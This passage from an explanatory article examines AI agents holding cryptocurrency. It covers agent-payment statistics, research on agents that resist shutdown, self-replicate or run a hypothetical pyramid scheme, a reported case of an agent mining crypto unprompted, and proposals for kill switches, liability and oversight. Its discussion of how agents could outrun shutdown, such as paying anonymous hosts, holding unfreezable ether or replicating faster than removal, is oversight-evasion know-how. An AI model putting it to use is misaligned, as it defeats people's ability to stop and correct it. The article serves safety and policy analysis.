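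Growth has also been unsteady. BeInCrypto reported that x402 payments fell from about 731,000 a day in December 2025 to 57,000 a day in February 2026. Based on Jin and colleagues' count, they had recovered to about 388,000 a day on Base alone by July. Ling and colleagues attribute the largest swings to a few operators starting and stopping their own campaigns. Customers who needed data for their work would probably not all leave and return at the same time.

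The July payments also had a strangely high ratio of sellers to buyers. Jin and colleagues found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, or about five to one. They interpret this as a market for frequent, very small services. But their method doesn't check whether a buyer and seller belong to the same operator, so some of the sellers may be buyers' extra wallets.

### What Virtuals, Olas and Fetch.ai can show

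Virtuals measures its success by "agentic GDP", which includes the value of assets that agents trade for their customers. This is a generous measure, because an agent that exchanges $1,000 of one token for another and charges $1 has sold only $1 of service. National statisticians likewise count a stockbroker's commission in GDP but not the price of the shares.

Payments between agents for work are a better guide. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a small independent tracker, lists 413,569 jobs between agents on Base and a total of about $1 million settled between agents. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average price was about $2.40. This is real activity, but the total is very small compared with the value of Virtuals' token, which investors put in the billions of dollars in January 2025.

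ASPERN lists 3.4 million paid requests for Olas, handled by 100 suppliers. That is substantial use for a small project, and it suggests that hiring agents with cryptocurrency works in practice. But we can't tell from the number of requests how much customers spent or whether they were independent of the suppliers, and the x402 data show how misleading a large count can be without that information. Of all the agent payments ASPERN tracks, 87% came from 446 addresses. About half of the 39,843 paying addresses paid only once.

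Fetch.ai's Almanac drops agents that stop renewing their entries, which is useful because many servers that are supposed to host agents don't respond. ASPERN contacted 2,040 such servers elsewhere, and only 270 answered. But an agent can renew its entry for years without finding a customer, so the Almanac doesn't measure how much paid work Fetch.ai's agents do.

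## Can an agent that holds its own money be switched off?

An agent that holds its own money can usually be switched off, because most agents run on a server that somebody rents, and either that person or the hosting company can shut it down. But the agent's money and any contracts it has published are on a blockchain, so they remain after the program stops. An agent that could pay for a new server before losing the old one would be harder to stop.

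In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (July 2025, since revised), Marino and Juels argue that this makes agents with wallets dangerous in a new way. Juels also works for Chainlink Labs, so the criticism comes partly from within the cryptocurrency industry.

### A pyramid scheme that outlives its author

The argument starts from four properties of blockchains: no central authority controls them, nobody can normally reverse a transaction, addresses don't carry names, and smart contracts let people trade without trusting each other. All four have legitimate uses, but they become a problem when an agent makes mistakes, works for a criminal, or is misaligned.

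An agent may also seek money without being told to, because money helps with almost any goal. Marino and Juels cite a case at Alibaba, where researchers found that an agent they were developing had tried to mine cryptocurrency without instructions. Marino and Juels would therefore test every agent's ability to use cryptocurrency before release, including agents that nobody plans to give a wallet.

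In their main hypothetical example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying early investors with later investors' money.

Marino and Juels call the first new route to harm "autonomy", meaning that the agent's activity is hard to stop or undo. A bank could freeze the scheme's account and perhaps reverse some of the payments, but nobody can delete the contract, so it can keep taking deposits after the agent has stopped running. If the agent is still running, it can spend the proceeds on other harmful projects.

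They call the second route "anonymity". Investigators can see the contract and every payment into it, but not who wrote it. Unless they can trace it to a particular agent, they don't know which server to shut down, and the agent can publish another scheme. They also can't tell how many existing schemes agents created, which makes it hard to judge how strict the rules should be.

The last route is "automaticity". A smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so strangers may work for an agent they have no reason to trust. These might include criminals, as well as honest sellers of computing power who don't know the customer is a program.

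According to Marino and Juels, none of these routes exists when an agent uses ordinary money. They consider the objection that blockchains already enabled these harms and only the executor is new, and reply that agents can work at a much larger scale, make errors, and adopt intermediate goals of their own. That is a good reason to expect more harmful contracts, including some that no person intended. But a human swindler can publish the same pyramid scheme, and it would be just as hard to remove. There is a stronger case that the agent itself poses a new problem. Police can arrest a swindler, and the fear of arrest deters others, but a program can't be arrested or deterred in this way, so it matters a great deal whether somebody can stop it.

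### The model, the server, the funds and the contracts

Different people control different parts of an agent. The company that runs its language model can close the agent's account. The Nous Research bot could not have generated text without OpenRouter. But an agent can change suppliers, and several of them accept cryptocurrency. If the model is openly available, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and its developer can't recall the copies.

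Shutting down the server stops any agent that runs in only one place, however much money it has. A trusted execution environment prevents the operator from reading the agent's key, but the operator can still cut the power. The agent may also depend on others for its keys. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes a service that gives keys to programs in such environments only if a contract lists them as authorised. Administrators can remove a program from the list, though they need several signatures and must wait out a delay. If an agent has working copies with many hosts, and no host or administrator controls them all, nobody can stop it by shutting down a server or withholding keys.

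Whether anyone can stop an agent from spending its money depends on the token and on the controls its owner set up beforehand. A spending cap or a required second signature limits the agent from the start. Without either, Circle and Tether can still freeze their stablecoins, and an exchange that keeps its customers' keys can lock an account. Nobody can freeze ordinary ether or bitcoin at an address if only the agent has the key.

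Defenders of blockchains point out that the money is at least easy to trace. Every payment is public, and regulated exchanges must identify their customers, so investigators can often put a name to an address when somebody cashes out. Marino and Juels accept this, and several of the defences they propose rely on it. But they expect some agents to learn to avoid regulated services, as criminals do, and note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the freezes.

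An agent also has less need to cash out than a person does, because it mostly needs computing power, which some companies sell for cryptocurrency. For an agent that pays this way, the hosting company and the stablecoin issuer are better places to intervene than the exchange where a thief would cash out.

Someone can stop a contract only if its author built in a way to do so. EigenLayer, a system on Ethereum through which people pledge cryptocurrency as security for other services, has a pause switch. According to EigenLayer's *Multisig Governance*, any one of 14 designated signers can use it in an emergency, but routine upgrades need three signatures out of six, and safety-critical changes must wait at least ten days.

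Marino and Juels want researchers to develop similar kill switches for contracts that agents publish. These would help when a contract has a bug, but an agent that meant to defraud people would leave the switch out unless its wallet refused to publish contracts without one. As a last resort, the blockchain's operators could agree to undo what happened, which Marino and Juels say has occurred at least once on Ethereum. Operators are unlikely to do this for an ordinary pyramid scheme.

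### Can Olas stop an Olas agent?

Olas has a group of trusted signers who can bypass a vote of its token holders in an emergency. As Autonolas describes it, these signers have power over the protocol, meaning the shared contracts that register agents and pay developers. A proposal to Autonolas DAO, the organisation of token holders, would change the code that restricts the signers and upgrade the contracts that manage agents. Such changes could disrupt an agent's registration, but they wouldn't stop its programs, which run on the operators' own computers.

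The agent's owner has more direct powers. Olas' *Life cycle of a service* explains that the owner can terminate an agent, which changes its status in the registry, and each operator can stop the copy on its own machine. The agent's copies jointly control the wallet that holds its money. If the owner chose the optional recovery module described in Olas' *autonomy service*, the owner can take over that wallet before registering new copies, even if the old copies never handed it back. With the module, an Olas agent is much more like a business with an owner than an independent one.

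### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an AI agent that nobody can shut down, perhaps with its own wallet and social media accounts. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself. They see it as an open research question how to detect and stop such an agent when no single party has the authority to intervene.

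*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the path to self-sovereignty into four levels. At level 1, an agent can use tools, but a sponsor pays for everything. At level 2, it earns enough to cover its own costs. At level 3, it can set up copies on other servers, and at level 4 it also revises its own code and strategies when conditions change. A level 2 agent still stops when its host shuts it down, even if it has plenty of money. No level 4 agent existed when the paper was written in April 2026.

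Agents already struggle to pay their own way. An agent's expected revenue has to cover model use, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or 168 dollars a week. They also cite an agent that reportedly earned about 200 dollars in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That would just cover the model's running cost. But most sellers in the x402 catalogue on Base have earned at most a few dollars in total.

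To survive repeated shutdowns, an agent must also start new copies faster than hosts remove old ones. If hosts remove five copies a day, the total grows when the agent starts six a day and eventually falls to zero when it starts four. Hosts therefore don't need to catch every copy, but they need to act quickly.

Allen and colleagues report that models have copied themselves on a single machine but could not fully replicate onto outside infrastructure. The models could do many of the separate steps but struggled especially with identity checks. The checks that keep honest agents from opening accounts therefore also hold back agents that nobody wants to multiply. A host that accepts cryptocurrency and asks for no identification removes one of the obstacles to replication.

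Newer evidence on replication comes from Palisade Research, which found in May 2026 that AI models could install working copies of an openly available model on other computers that the researchers had deliberately made insecure (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). Real networks often have better defences. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents for familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control. But both sets of results come from models that have since been surpassed, so they are weak evidence of the limits of today's agents.

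*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, says that no human can stop the agents in Spore.fun, an existing experiment in which agents with their own wallets breed and compete. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this type depend on issuing memecoins for their income, which leaves them exposed to changes in platforms' policies. Even if nobody can switch such an agent off, it could run out of money if a policy change cut off that income.

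In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI agent that could supposedly earn its living, improve itself and replicate without people. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that thousands of these agents were running and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. If so, they were probably spending a sponsor's money much faster than they earned any. Wen argues that developing AI autonomy openly is safer than developing it in secret. Outsiders can study open code, but that doesn't help them stop a copy that is already running.

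Vitalik Buterin's reply began "Bro, this is wrong". According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. He wrote that doing so currently produces slop instead of solving people's problems, and that it raises the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

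On the same day, Buterin promoted two planned changes to Ethereum that together would get almost any valid transaction onto the blockchain quickly, even if the companies that assemble its blocks tried to censor it. Buterin wants Ethereum to free people, not to create something that acts on its own. But the changes would also protect a runaway agent's payments, since Ethereum processes them like anyone else's.

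Most agents are far from this kind of independence. In *SoK* (2025), Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues sort blockchain agents into those that answer questions, those that carry out explicit instructions and those that pursue a goal over many steps. They called the goal-directed ones "largely experimental", and the standard design they describe lets a human approve a transaction before the wallet signs it.

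### Who is the operator?

If nobody can stop the pyramid scheme, its victims will want to sue somebody. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) argues that responsibility for a "sovereign" agent, whose keys are sealed in a trusted execution environment, spreads across the model provider, the chip maker, the computing network and the token holders, none of whom can see inside the agent or stop it. But it also observes that people set up such agents to make money, and that the person behind one sets its objective and collects the profits. That person is the obvious defendant, but the case is harder when they can't be identified, have died, or have really given up both control and profits.

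American financial rules make a similar distinction. Allen and colleagues explain that since 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, has counted businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. In 2019 FinCEN added services that mix users' coins to hide their origin. American prosecutors relied on this in their case against Roman Storm, a developer of the mixing service Tornado Cash. The argument was about who kept the service running rather than who first wrote its unchangeable contracts.

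That test is hard to apply to an agent that funds, publishes and runs a service by itself. If an owner set the goal and takes the profits, a prosecutor can argue that the owner runs the service through the agent. But Allen and colleagues think it is unclear who would face enforcement if no human directs the agent's transactions.

Courts have so far looked for the people responsible for the software. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge allowed product liability claims against the developers of an AI chatbot to go ahead. Qu and colleagues also discuss giving a limited legal personality, like a company's, to agents that their developers no longer control. A court could then fine the agent, or a regulator could require it to carry insurance or put up a deposit.

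People could use the agent to do harm and let it take the blame. Qu and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who materially helps to deploy the agent, or benefits from its deployment, should keep some liability, and that authorities should be able to freeze or seize its funds. Authorities can seize USDC, because Circle can carry out a court's order, but not ether under a key that only the agent has. An agent designed to escape the law would presumably hold ether. A compulsory deposit is more promising for agents whose owners want to trade legally, because the money would be accessible before anything went wrong.

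### A boundary around the agent economy

Tomašev and colleagues would rather contain the damage than assign blame afterwards. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade, and want its designers to control how permeable it is to the human economy. The pyramid scheme could take people's savings if the sandbox were fully permeable, but could cheat only other agents if it were well sealed.

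Since agents trade too fast for people to check each transaction, the proposal has several layers of oversight. AI overseers would watch the market and flag signs of fraud or instability. Automated adjudicators could then freeze an account or hold a transaction while they gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Regulators could revoke an agent's credentials and might even outlaw transactions with unregistered agents. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying this in small pilots first, such as with agents managing a university campus's energy grid.

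Defenders of open networks can object that a freeze requires someone with the power to impose it, and that open blockchains exist to keep anyone from having that power. An overseer able to stop a pyramid scheme could also use that power against a competitor or a political dissident. These defenders may also distrust the proposal because most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies Olas fears will own everyone's agents. But the proposal's authors share part of that worry, since they warn against "walled gardens" and call for open standards so that agents from different makers can find each other and trade.

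The two sides also agree about some of the technology. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof records of what agents do, which blockchains are good at keeping. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which is broadly favourable to blockchain payments, concedes that a blockchain "does not make agents trustworthy" and recommends wallet limits, logs and governance procedures as well. The two sides still disagree about who may freeze an agent, and whether an agent may trade without accepting anyone's authority to freeze it. Published rules, a right of appeal and several independent overseers would partly meet the objection to such authority, but would not satisfy people who reject every gatekeeper.

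It would also be hard to get everyone to take part. Tomašev and colleagues stress that permeability results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it. If most exchanges turned unregistered agents away, an exchange that admitted them would gain their business and make the boundary more permeable. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, because they could move between providers and countries. They add that even a few could do a lot of harm, as early malware did. Having fewer such agents would still be better, and an agent that only a few hosts will serve has fewer places to go when one shuts it down.
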